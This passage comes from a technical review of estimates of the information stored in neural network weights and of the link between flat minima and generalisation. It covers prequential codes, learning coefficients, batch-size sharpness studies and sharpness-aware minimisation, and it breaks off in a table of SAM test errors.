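Achille and colleagues built a model simple enough that they could compute both the Gaussian and the Shannon information. Each dataset consists of 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean between −1 and 1. The model has a single weight, which a fixed function converts into a guess at the mean. Several values of the weight give the same guess, but the minima near zero are sharper. They trained the model on many datasets to estimate the mixture of noisy-weight distributions, and from that mixture they estimated the Shannon information at about 4 nats. They report a Gaussian information of 4,000 to 5,000 nats, using the Gaussian prior that gave the lowest average.

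The Shannon value is plausible. Locating a mean in that range to within Gaussian noise of 0.1 takes about 1.6 nats, and the rest could specify which of the equivalent minima training reached. The Gaussian value of 4,000 nats is hard to reconcile with the formula. For one weight under the best Gaussian prior, the average divergence is the logarithm of the prior's standard deviation divided by that of the noise (taking a geometric mean if the noise varies), so the prior would have to be about 10¹⁷³⁷ times as wide as the noise. Either the prior was far from the best one or the calculation contains an error, so the model is weak evidence of how loose the Gaussian bound is. The model's other result, that smaller batches lowered both the Shannon information and the log determinant of F, does not depend on the Gaussian value.

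For larger networks, Achille and colleagues report the trace of F. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data. The trace was much lower with small batches than with large ones. It also rose with the number of classes in the training set, as we would expect if the trace reflects how much the network has to learn.

But the trace does not measure information, and layer rescaling can change it. The networks also differed in other ways. In 30 passes through the data, a batch ten times as large allows a tenth as many updates, so the networks trained with large batches may have fitted the data less closely, and F tends to be larger when predictions are less confident. Training on more classes also involves more images and outputs.

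They also measured how far the weights move when the data change, since their approximation for mutual information depends on this. They trained a convolutional network twice to tell handwritten zeros from ones, making the same random choices both times but replacing one training image. The two sets of final weights were close together compared with the width of the low-loss region estimated from F, which suggests that the network had not memorised that image. To estimate the total information, they would have to repeat this for many changes to the dataset.

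### An estimate from training gradients

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, proposed an estimate that is cheap enough to track during training. Their coding prior is a Gaussian whose covariance matches how much the trained weights would vary across resampled datasets. They approximate this covariance by F⁻¹/N, with F averaged over examples. They then assume that Q and P have proportional covariances, which makes the determinant and trace terms of the divergence constant. Only the position term remains, and up to a constant factor it is

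N ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the displacement from the centre of the prior to the trained weights. This is a relative measure, and it leaves out the term ½ log det H that linked information to the volume of the low-loss region. Curvature matters only because moving in a steep direction adds more than moving in a flat one.

On MNIST, the estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then fell slowly, with each of four activation functions. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. A simpler explanation for the fall is that they compute F from gradients on the training labels, which makes it a version of the empirical Fisher. These gradients shrink as the network fits its data, so the estimate can fall towards zero even if the weights lose no information. They also take the centre of the prior from a preliminary round of training, so the estimate leaves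 out whatever the network learned in that round.

The comparisons between finished networks are more informative. On MNIST, wider networks had a smaller generalisation gap and a lower estimate of the information in their weights, even though their weights had a larger norm. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose with the share of random labels. Of the several batch sizes tested, 16 gave the lowest estimate and the smallest gap. The batch-size result is less convincing because the calculation uses gradients averaged over a batch, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the gradients, which lowers the estimate.

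Wang and colleagues also used the information as a penalty when training a VGG network, a type of convolutional network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.0% to 80.2%, compared with 79.0% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 93.6% to 93.9% on images of house numbers, which is within the margin of error. Their method also adds noise to every update, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. The baseline is weak, since Blier and Ollivier reached 93% on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network trained with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images).

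### Sending the labels in instalments

Blier and Ollivier wanted to know how well deep networks compress their training labels once the code includes the network. Besides the noisy-weight code of Hinton and van Camp, they used a *prequential* code, which never sends the weights:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels with the uniform code.
2. Sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far, using the same random choices.
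3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the predictions of this network.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

On CIFAR-10, the network was retrained each time the number of labels doubled, from 10 to 40,960. The table gives the total code length for the labels in kilobits (693 nats each) and the network's test accuracy. For stored weights, the code length includes only the weights.

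| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights compressed for storage | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Noisy weights | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

(Another table in the paper gives 22.2 kilobits for noisy weights on MNIST, and higher accuracies, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

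The noisy-weight code was about six times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though its training minimises its length. It was also shortest for small networks with poor accuracy. Any estimate that relies on independent Gaussian noise may therefore greatly overstate how much information the weights need to hold.

Blier and Ollivier could not explain the gap, but they suggested several possible causes. The search for the best Q may have failed, or independent Gaussians may fit the low-loss region badly. Even the ideal Bayesian code, which averages the predictions of all weights, might be longer than the prequential one. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because several Gaussian priors gave similar results. Their prequential code also benefited from dropout, early stopping and, on CIFAR-10, data augmentation. The receiver knows these methods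 in advance, so they add nothing to the code length.

The prequential length can also be used to estimate the information in the weights. Blier and Ollivier suggest subtracting the final network's loss on the same labels from it, which leaves the extra length needed because the receiver did not start with the final weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead plots the loss on each new label against the number of labels already sent, and takes the area between the curve and the level at which it settles as the estimate.

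The two estimates can differ considerably. The CIFAR-10 code is 31,400 nats long. If the final network had almost no training loss, nearly all of this would count as information under the first definition. If its loss on new images settled at 0.25 nats, the second definition would subtract 12,500 nats.

Both estimates also include the extra code length that results from learning badly from small samples. Blier and Ollivier's VGG network did worse than the uniform code until it had seen about 1,000 labels. Switching to whichever network predicted best at each stage shortened the code by 10.7 kilobits, or about 7,400 nats, without changing the final network. Part of the information attributed to the weights therefore reflected how the network behaved early in training.

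*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential *regret*, the excess of the prequential code length over a reference code length, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The prior for this description is the distribution of trained weights that the learning algorithm produces for the given inputs. This prior resembles the mixture prior that gives the Shannon information, but it can be very different from a fixed Gaussian. None of these calculations uses the Hessian, so a short prequential code is not evidence of a flat minimum.

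### When the Hessian has zero eigenvalues

When the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, the determinant formula works only with a finite prior variance, and the answer then depends on that variance. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids the Hessian by measuring how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights, within a bounded range, whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. If the loss is an analytic function (one that a power series describes near every point), then for small ε

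V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here and in the rest of this section, λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number m matters much less. Reducing the tolerance tenfold adds about λ log 10 nats to −log V, the length needed to specify a point in the region.

| Loss near the minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | λ | Nats per tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2.30 |
| w₁² | 2 and 0 | ½ | 1.15 |
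| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 and 0 | ½ | 1.15 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 and 0 | ¼ | 0.58 |

The Hessian is zero for both of the last two losses, but their low-loss regions shrink at different rates. λ is k/2 when all k eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and can be much lower otherwise.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used the learning coefficient to extend the MDL principle to neural networks. They construct a two-part code as follows:

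1. Choose a tolerance proportional to 1/N. A finer one would specify the model more precisely than N examples can justify.
2. Pick a finite list of models such that every model in the family is within this tolerance, in KL divergence, of one on the list.
3. Give each model on the list a probability proportional to the volume of weights that produce nearly the same predictions, so that models with more volume have shorter codes.
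4. Send the model on the list closest to the best fit, then the data.

They prove that this code is longer than one built from the true source of the data by

λ log N − (m − 1) log log N

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. They assume that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source exactly.

For the CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 weights, λ = k/2 would give 8.9 million nats for N = 50,000. The counting bound is uninformative above 50,000 nats, so λ would have to be below about 4,600, or 0.003 per weight, for the bound to be useful. This limit is rough, because the bounded term may be large for a real network.

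Curvature has little effect on the length of this code. Multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by 100 makes the minimum a hundred times sharper but leaves λ at 1, and it adds log 100 = 4.6 nats to the code length, however many examples there are. Rescaling layers by a fixed factor also leaves λ unchanged, because it multiplies small volumes by a constant. The learning coefficient therefore avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection, but it is the same for two minima that differ only in how steep their quadratic directions are.

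The theory also explains why the prequential code can measure the same thing as the two-part code. In Bayesian learning, the expected excess loss on a new example after n examples is about λ/n. Adding this up over N examples gives about λ log N, which is also the main term of the two-part code.

### Testing the learning coefficient on language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimate a local version for the region around the trained weights. They sample weights from a Gibbs distribution with an extra term that holds the samples near the trained ones. With the loss summed over examples and β as the trade-off parameter, the estimate is

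(average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)/β

A steep quadratic direction contributes ½, a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and a perfectly flat one contributes nothing. The ½ matches the calculation for Gaussian noise, where the best noise raised the loss by about β/2 in every steep direction. The extra term acts as the prior and causes a similar problem, because strengthening it makes directions with moderate curvature count for less. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limits of their method are its sensitivity to such settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

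They compared this estimate with how well the Pythia language models compress, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This number rose with the estimated learning coefficient, and a straight line accounted for 98% of its variation over a large range of checkpoints. Factorising the weight matrices also tended to compress the models less well when the coefficient was higher.

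The two measurements agree closely, but several things weaken this as a test of the theory. The coefficient rises steadily during training, so anything else that does the same will correlate with it. The fits leave out some checkpoints. A rise of 0.5 nats per token is also large for a theory about vanishingly small tolerances, although other tolerances gave similar results. Finally, the formula predicts a linear relation with the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values.

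The argument that links rounding to λ is also incomplete. It compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but a cubic cell may not fit inside a long, thin valley of the same volume. For two weights with loss w₁², the argument gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, but the first weight needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. Evenly spaced rounding has to give the second weight the same number of bits as the first, although its value doesn't affect the loss.

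If rounding errors behave like independent noise, the half-trace formula describes the experiment more directly. Rounding to values spaced s apart adds noise of variance s²/12 to each weight, so the loss rises by about s² tr(H)/24. The experiment may therefore mainly have shown that the estimated coefficient rises and falls with the Hessian trace.

### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume at a chosen tolerance instead of the rate at which it shrinks. Their region contains every point that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without the cost exceeding that tolerance. They prefer to use the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions as the cost, which requires no labels. The ordinary volume of such a region is often infinite. For example, if a pixel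 is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value. They therefore measure the region's probability under the distribution used to initialize the weights.

Minus the logarithm of this probability is approximately the bits-back code length, with the initial distribution as the coding prior. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights and a threshold of 0.01 nats, the probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The code length is therefore about 830 million nats, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits usually used to store a weight. Either the method misses much of the volume, or the initial distribution is a poor coding prior for weights that have moved far during training.

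The basic method estimates the region's volume by drawing random directions, finding the distance r at which the cost reaches the threshold in each, and averaging r to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends just 1% further contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. The average is correct in principle, but nearly all of it comes from directions that a random sample will never include. Scherlis and Belrose say the estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

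To reduce the error, they sample flat directions more often and correct for this in the estimate. In large networks they find these directions from running averages of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already stores. The corrected estimate is still right on average and never negative, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 100, which is only 4.6 nats. A larger estimate is therefore almost always better, and the method in effect gives a lower limit on the volume and an upper limit on the information.

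Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks with poor test performance occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. The region also shrank as language models trained, so their description length grew. Scherlis and Belrose interpret these results using the *volume hypothesis*, according to which simple functions occupy more of the weight space and training tends to find low-loss regions in proportion to their volume. They think a strict version, in which training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks.

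The coding argument predicts the link between small low-loss regions and overfitting. However, two networks can be compared only if the method misses about the same share of the volume in each. An overfitted network could seem to hold more information just because its low-loss region has a more irregular shape, which random directions represent less well.

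## Comparing flatness with test error across trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks occupied smaller low-loss regions, but this may be true only of the networks they measured. To test the link more widely, researchers train many networks with different settings and check whether the flatter ones have lower test errors. Most researchers measure sharpness because the information in the weights is much harder to estimate.

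### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches let many processors share the work of training, but the resulting networks often do worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) studied this problem by training six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They trained until the loss stopped improving, and repeated each setting five times.

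Their sharpness measure is the largest rise in the average loss within a small box around the trained weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss. In the table, each weight w can move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1).

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
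| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower accuracy every time, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while for an AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose only ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The large-batch minima were also steep along only about 5% of the dimensions of the weight space and fairly flat along the rest.

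Some of the difference in sharpness may come from the scale of the weights. The box only partly corrects for scale. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the measure is about nine times higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). All six networks also use batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values across the batch, so multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by 5 leaves the function unchanged but divides the loss's curvature in those weights by 25. Small-batch training moved the weights 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch training did. If it also made the weights larger, that alone would make its minima look flatter.

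An appendix to the same paper contains a counterexample. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly altered copies of the images to the training data, the large-batch VGG network did about as well as the small-batch one on CIFAR-10 (90.3% against 89.8%) and better on CIFAR-100 (65.9% against 63.1%). Its minima were still sharp, with sharpness values of 469 and 271. They didn't report the small-batch sharpness values, saying these were similar to the earlier ones.

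Keskar and colleagues also saved a copy of a network trained with small batches after each of 100 passes through the data, then continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few passes ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, and later copies ended at flatter minima with better accuracy. They concluded that small-batch training reaches a flat region, where large-batch training can then converge. However, the later copies had also received many more updates.

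### Training for longer

The number of updates turned out to matter a great deal. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, a batch size of 4,096 allows only one update for every 32 with a batch size of 128. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, made three changes to large-batch training:

- They raised the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, here about 5.7, which keeps the random part of each update the same size.
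- They computed the batch normalisation statistics over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
- They trained for 32 times as many passes, so that the number of updates was the same as with small batches.

For a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, training reached 92.8% accuracy with small batches and 86.1% with large ones. The higher learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.3%, the new statistics then raised it to 90.5%, and the extra passes raised it to 93.1%. Across six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, large-batch training with all three changes was usually more accurate than small-batch training, and never more than 0.2 points less accurate. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Goyal and colleagues then trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

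Hoffer and colleagues found that updates at a high learning rate can be useful even after the validation error has stopped changing. The benefit appears later, when the learning rate falls. This may explain why longer training helped, even though Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped improving.

These results show that large batches don't have to harm test accuracy, but they don't refute the idea that flat minima are better. Hoffer and colleagues assume this idea in their informal explanation. They observed that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. The weights have to travel at least a distance d to reach a minimum of width d, so the number of updates needed would grow exponentially with d. Large-batch training with few updates would then stop before reaching any wide minimum. Hoffer and colleagues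 did not report the sharpness of their networks, so we don't know whether the longer runs ended at flatter minima.

### Gradient noise as a temperature

Small batches might lead to flat minima because they make training noisier. The gradient from a batch of B examples equals the gradient for the whole training set plus a random error. With learning rate η, this error adds noise of covariance (η²/B)C to each update, where C is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of individual examples. If we measure training time by adding up the learning rates of all updates, one unit of time contains 1/η updates, so the noise accumulated in that time has covariance (η/B)C. The ratio η/B therefore behaves like a temperature T, up to a constant factor. Halving the batch size has the same effect on T as doubling the learning rate.

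Achille and colleagues combine this with the Eyring–Kramers law, a result from physics about how long a randomly shaken particle takes to leave a valley. The easiest way out of a minimum w* leads over a saddle point s, the highest point on the lowest path to another minimum. The expected escape time is

(2π/|μ|) exp([U(s) − U(w*)]/T), with U(w) = L(w) + (T/2) log |det H(w)|

where μ is the one negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle, and U is the *free energy*. (Achille and colleagues write the formula with F in place of H.) Substituting U gives an escape time proportional to

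exp([L(s) − L(w*)]/T) / √det H(w*)

The network leaves a sharp minimum sooner than a flat one when the barriers are equally high. If det H is a hundred times larger, the escape is ten times faster. The free energy also has the same form as the objective C(Q) for Gaussian noise, except that T replaces β and the position term is missing. If the formula applied to real training, noisy training would by itself trade training loss against one part of the information in the weights.

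A loss function of a single weight could have a sharp minimum with loss 0 and curvature 10,000, and a flat minimum with loss 1 and curvature 1. In the long run, the weight's probability density is proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the loss and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the weight is about 37 times as likely to be near the flat minimum as near the sharp one. At T = 0.1, it is about 220 times as likely to be near the sharp minimum, because the difference in loss matters more at lower T.

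If both minima have the same loss, however, T cancels out, and the flat one is 100 times as likely at every temperature. Keskar and colleagues found that small and large batches reached similar training losses, so on this account batch size should make little difference after long enough training. It could still matter because training is short. A barrier of height 1 multiplies the escape time by 2.7 at T = 1 and by about 22,000 at T = 0.1, so a network trained with large batches might never leave the first valley it enters. This would fit the finding that extra updates help. Hoffer and colleagues' adjusted large-batch runs had less than a fifth of the small-batch temperature, but many more updates than ordinary large-batch training.

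The formula assumes small steps and noise that is equally strong in all directions, and Achille and colleagues say it does not apply to ordinary small-batch training. In such training, the noise covariance is proportional to C, which is typically large in a few steep directions and close to zero in most others. The noise also shrinks as the network fits its data, and at a perfect fit every example's gradient is zero, so no noise remains to push the weights out of even a very sharp minimum.

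Achille and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues' extension to uneven noise and argue that training still favours flatter minima as the temperature rises. In their one-weight model, smaller batches moved the trained weights away from the sharp minima. But Xu and colleagues showed that noise can push a network towards sharper minima when the label noise differs between outputs. The free energy also contains log det H, which has the usual problems with zero eigenvalues and layer rescaling.

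### Ranking thousands of networks

Testing whether flatness predicts test error across different training settings requires varying more than batch size. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to compare over 40 generalisation measures. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training when the average loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would have helped to predict the generalisation gap.

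Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, first over all pairs of networks. This score can be misleading. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, so a measure that ranks networks by depth and breaks ties at random gets a τ of 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of the seven settings, calculated τ within each group of three, and averaged the results. The depth-based measure averages only 0.11 across all seven settings.

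| Measure | Batch size | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout | All pairs | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
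| Norm of the weights | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| The setting itself | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 | – | – |

The best measure was worst-case sharpness relative to weight size. To compute it, Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest relative change in the weights that keeps training error below 10% even in the worst direction, then took its reciprocal. The measure's τ of 0.48 means that it ranked 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound, which multiplies the largest singular values of the layers, ranked only 23% correctly, so a higher bound usually went with a smaller generalization gap.

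This is the strongest support for flatness among the large comparisons, although it fits the coding argument only loosely. That argument supports measuring volume or average loss under noise, but the worst-case measure did better. The last row of the table also weakens the result. It shows how well the setting alone predicts the gap, using rules of thumb such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap". These rules predicted the gap better than sharpness did for batch size, depth and dropout, and nearly as well for learning rate.

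Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sharpness helps predict the gap once the settings are known. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much knowing which network was sharper reduced the uncertainty about which had the larger gap, given the values of up to two settings. In the least favourable case, the reduction was 5.4%. This was the best result for any measure, and similar to the result for the true gap with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added. They could not hold all seven settings fixed, because they had only one network for each combination.

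Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's results across situations. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in the tenth has an average success rate of 90%, but a theory based on it is wrong about the tenth. They argue that a theory should be judged by its worst failure, so they scored 24 measures by their worst result. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size, and tested whether each measure predicted if the gap between training and test error would rise or fall when a setting changed.

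No measure did better than a coin flip by this standard, and each one always mispredicted the effect of at least one change of setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had trouble predicting the effects of width and depth. Some measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds still worked in a large share of the cases with different widths and depths, while measures based on norms were better at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

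Under the worst-case standard, a single failure outweighs any number of successes. That is reasonable for a claim that flatness explains generalisation everywhere, but too strict for a claim about a limited range of networks. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope. Their example is a linear classifier whose error bound depends on the norm of its weights. The bound may predict the error well across ordinary training runs, even though changing the norm after training does not affect the error. Similarly, raw sharpness may predict error well across ordinary runs, even though rescaling the layers changes the sharpness without affecting the error.

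### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended the comparison to larger networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures the step in each weight relative to that weight's size, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weaker one, that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too. They found no support for either hypothesis in any of three collections of networks.

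The first collection contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. When Andriushchenko and colleagues standardised the networks' scores, sharpness mainly separated networks trained with dropout or randomly skipped layers from the others, which did not match how the networks divided by test error. Networks first trained on a larger image dataset had much lower test error but similar or higher sharpness.

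Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared 72 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Of these, 71 were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest ImageNet error, and on three collections of unusual images, such as sketches, the sharper versions consistently did better. They attribute this to the learning rate. A low learning rate leaves the network at a sharper point, but it also preserves more of CLIP's original features, which work better on unusual images because CLIP learned them from far more data than ImageNet contains.

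The last collection was 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs using identical settings but different random seeds. Their accuracies on ordinary test data were almost the same, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. But on one set of sentence pairs unlike the training data, the errors ranged from 45% to 95%, and their correlation with sharpness was still no higher than 0.04. This may be partly because of how sharpness was measured. Da Silva and colleagues' geodesic sharpness correlated positively with the generalisation gap for BERT models, but it made the negative correlation for ImageNet classifiers stronger.

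The ImageNet transformers also had not fully fitted their training data. Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise in loss depends mostly on the gradient, so the measure may depend little on curvature. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Some of the transformers with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness, and the correlation between sharpness and test error was −0.68 for one version of the measure.

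### How the choice of networks changes the result

The ResNets show how a correlation can disappear when a study includes more kinds of network. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks usually had higher test errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 by one version of the measure and −0.36 by another. To see how this can happen, suppose that two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 8% and 9%, and that two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 4% and 5%. Within each group, the sharper network has the higher error, so τ is 1. Across all four, τ is −0.33, because augmentation lowered the error for a reason unrelated to sharpness.

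The learning rate can create a correlation in a similar way. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks with the same augmentation. The largest Hessian eigenvalue depends on the learning rate even more directly, because in full-batch gradient descent it tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. A high learning rate often lowers the test error of networks trained from scratch, which makes flatter networks look better. For CLIP on unusual images, it raised the error, so sharper networks looked better. Batch size and weight decay also change training noise, so varying them may largely repeat the experiment of varying the learning rate.

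Even without such side effects, the right measure depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a network that multiplies each input by a product uᵢvᵢ and adds up the results. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the sizes of these products, and its worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. Products of (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 on both measures, while products of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give an average-case sharpness of 2 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.5, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all inputs matter about equally. In 200 such networks trained on a task where 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, the average-case measure had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss.

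The choice of optimiser can also change the result. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes its singular values roughly equal, so that a few directions don't dominate. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, Adam and plain small-batch gradient descent (SGD). They tuned each optimiser, then ran it 64 times with either a fixed or a steadily falling learning rate. The table shows the averages, using the most accurate Muon variant.

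| Learning rate | Optimiser | Validation accuracy | Generalisation gap (points) | Adaptive sharpness (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 90% | 7 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | SGD | 80% | 7 | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 87% | 4 | 1.93 |
| Falling | Muon | 94% | 6 | 0.71 |
| Falling | SGD | 92% | 6 | 0.32 |
| Falling | Adam | 92% | 7 | 0.56 |

With a fixed learning rate, sharper runs of the same optimiser tended to have larger gaps. The Pearson correlation was between 0.45 and 0.69, so sharpness accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation. This pattern did not hold between optimisers. Adam had the smallest gap, although its minima were more than twice as sharp as Muon's. A falling learning rate gave better accuracy for every optimiser, but with it Čović and colleagues did not find the predicted correlation even among runs of the same optimiser. Muon then had the sharpest minima and the highest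 accuracy.

Optimisers also differ in how much curvature they can tolerate without diverging. Čović and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the training data for every update. They measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, adjusted for how each optimiser rescales the gradient. This value stayed near the stability limit for Adam and the similar RMSprop, but went well beyond the limit for Muon without training diverging. If Muon finds a sharper minimum, the sharpness may therefore reflect only how much curvature Muon can tolerate.

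Runs that differ only in their random seed avoid most of these problems, since the settings cannot cause the correlation. But such runs are often too similar to be informative. In the Muon study, the gaps had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points when the learning rate fell during training, which left little variation for sharpness to predict. When the learning rate was fixed, the validation accuracy of SGD had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but the weights were probably still changing a lot with each update. A run that stopped at a bad moment could have both a steep loss surface and a low validation accuracy without one causing the other.

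## Experiments that change flatness on purpose

Correlations between sharpness and test error are hard to interpret because the learning rate, data augmentation and other settings affect both. Researchers can instead change the training objective to favour flatter or sharper minima, and see whether the test error changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that reducing sharpness during training can improve generalisation, although they found little correlation between sharpness and generalisation among trained networks. In this section, the loss L is an average over training examples.

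### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest loss exactly would be slow, so each update approximates it:

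1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to the point w + ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step there, using the second gradient.

Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one weight and 1 in another, and the gradient is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.05, the second gradient is about (15, 1.005). It is 50% larger in the steep direction and almost unchanged in the flat one.

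SAM computes two gradients per update, so each pass through the data takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. On CIFAR, Foret and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training both for the same number of passes as SAM and for twice as many, and reported the better result. The table gives test errors, which for ImageNet training from scratch are each method's best over 100, 200 and 400 passes.

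| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, basic augmentation | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100, strongest regularisation | 10.6% | 10.3% |
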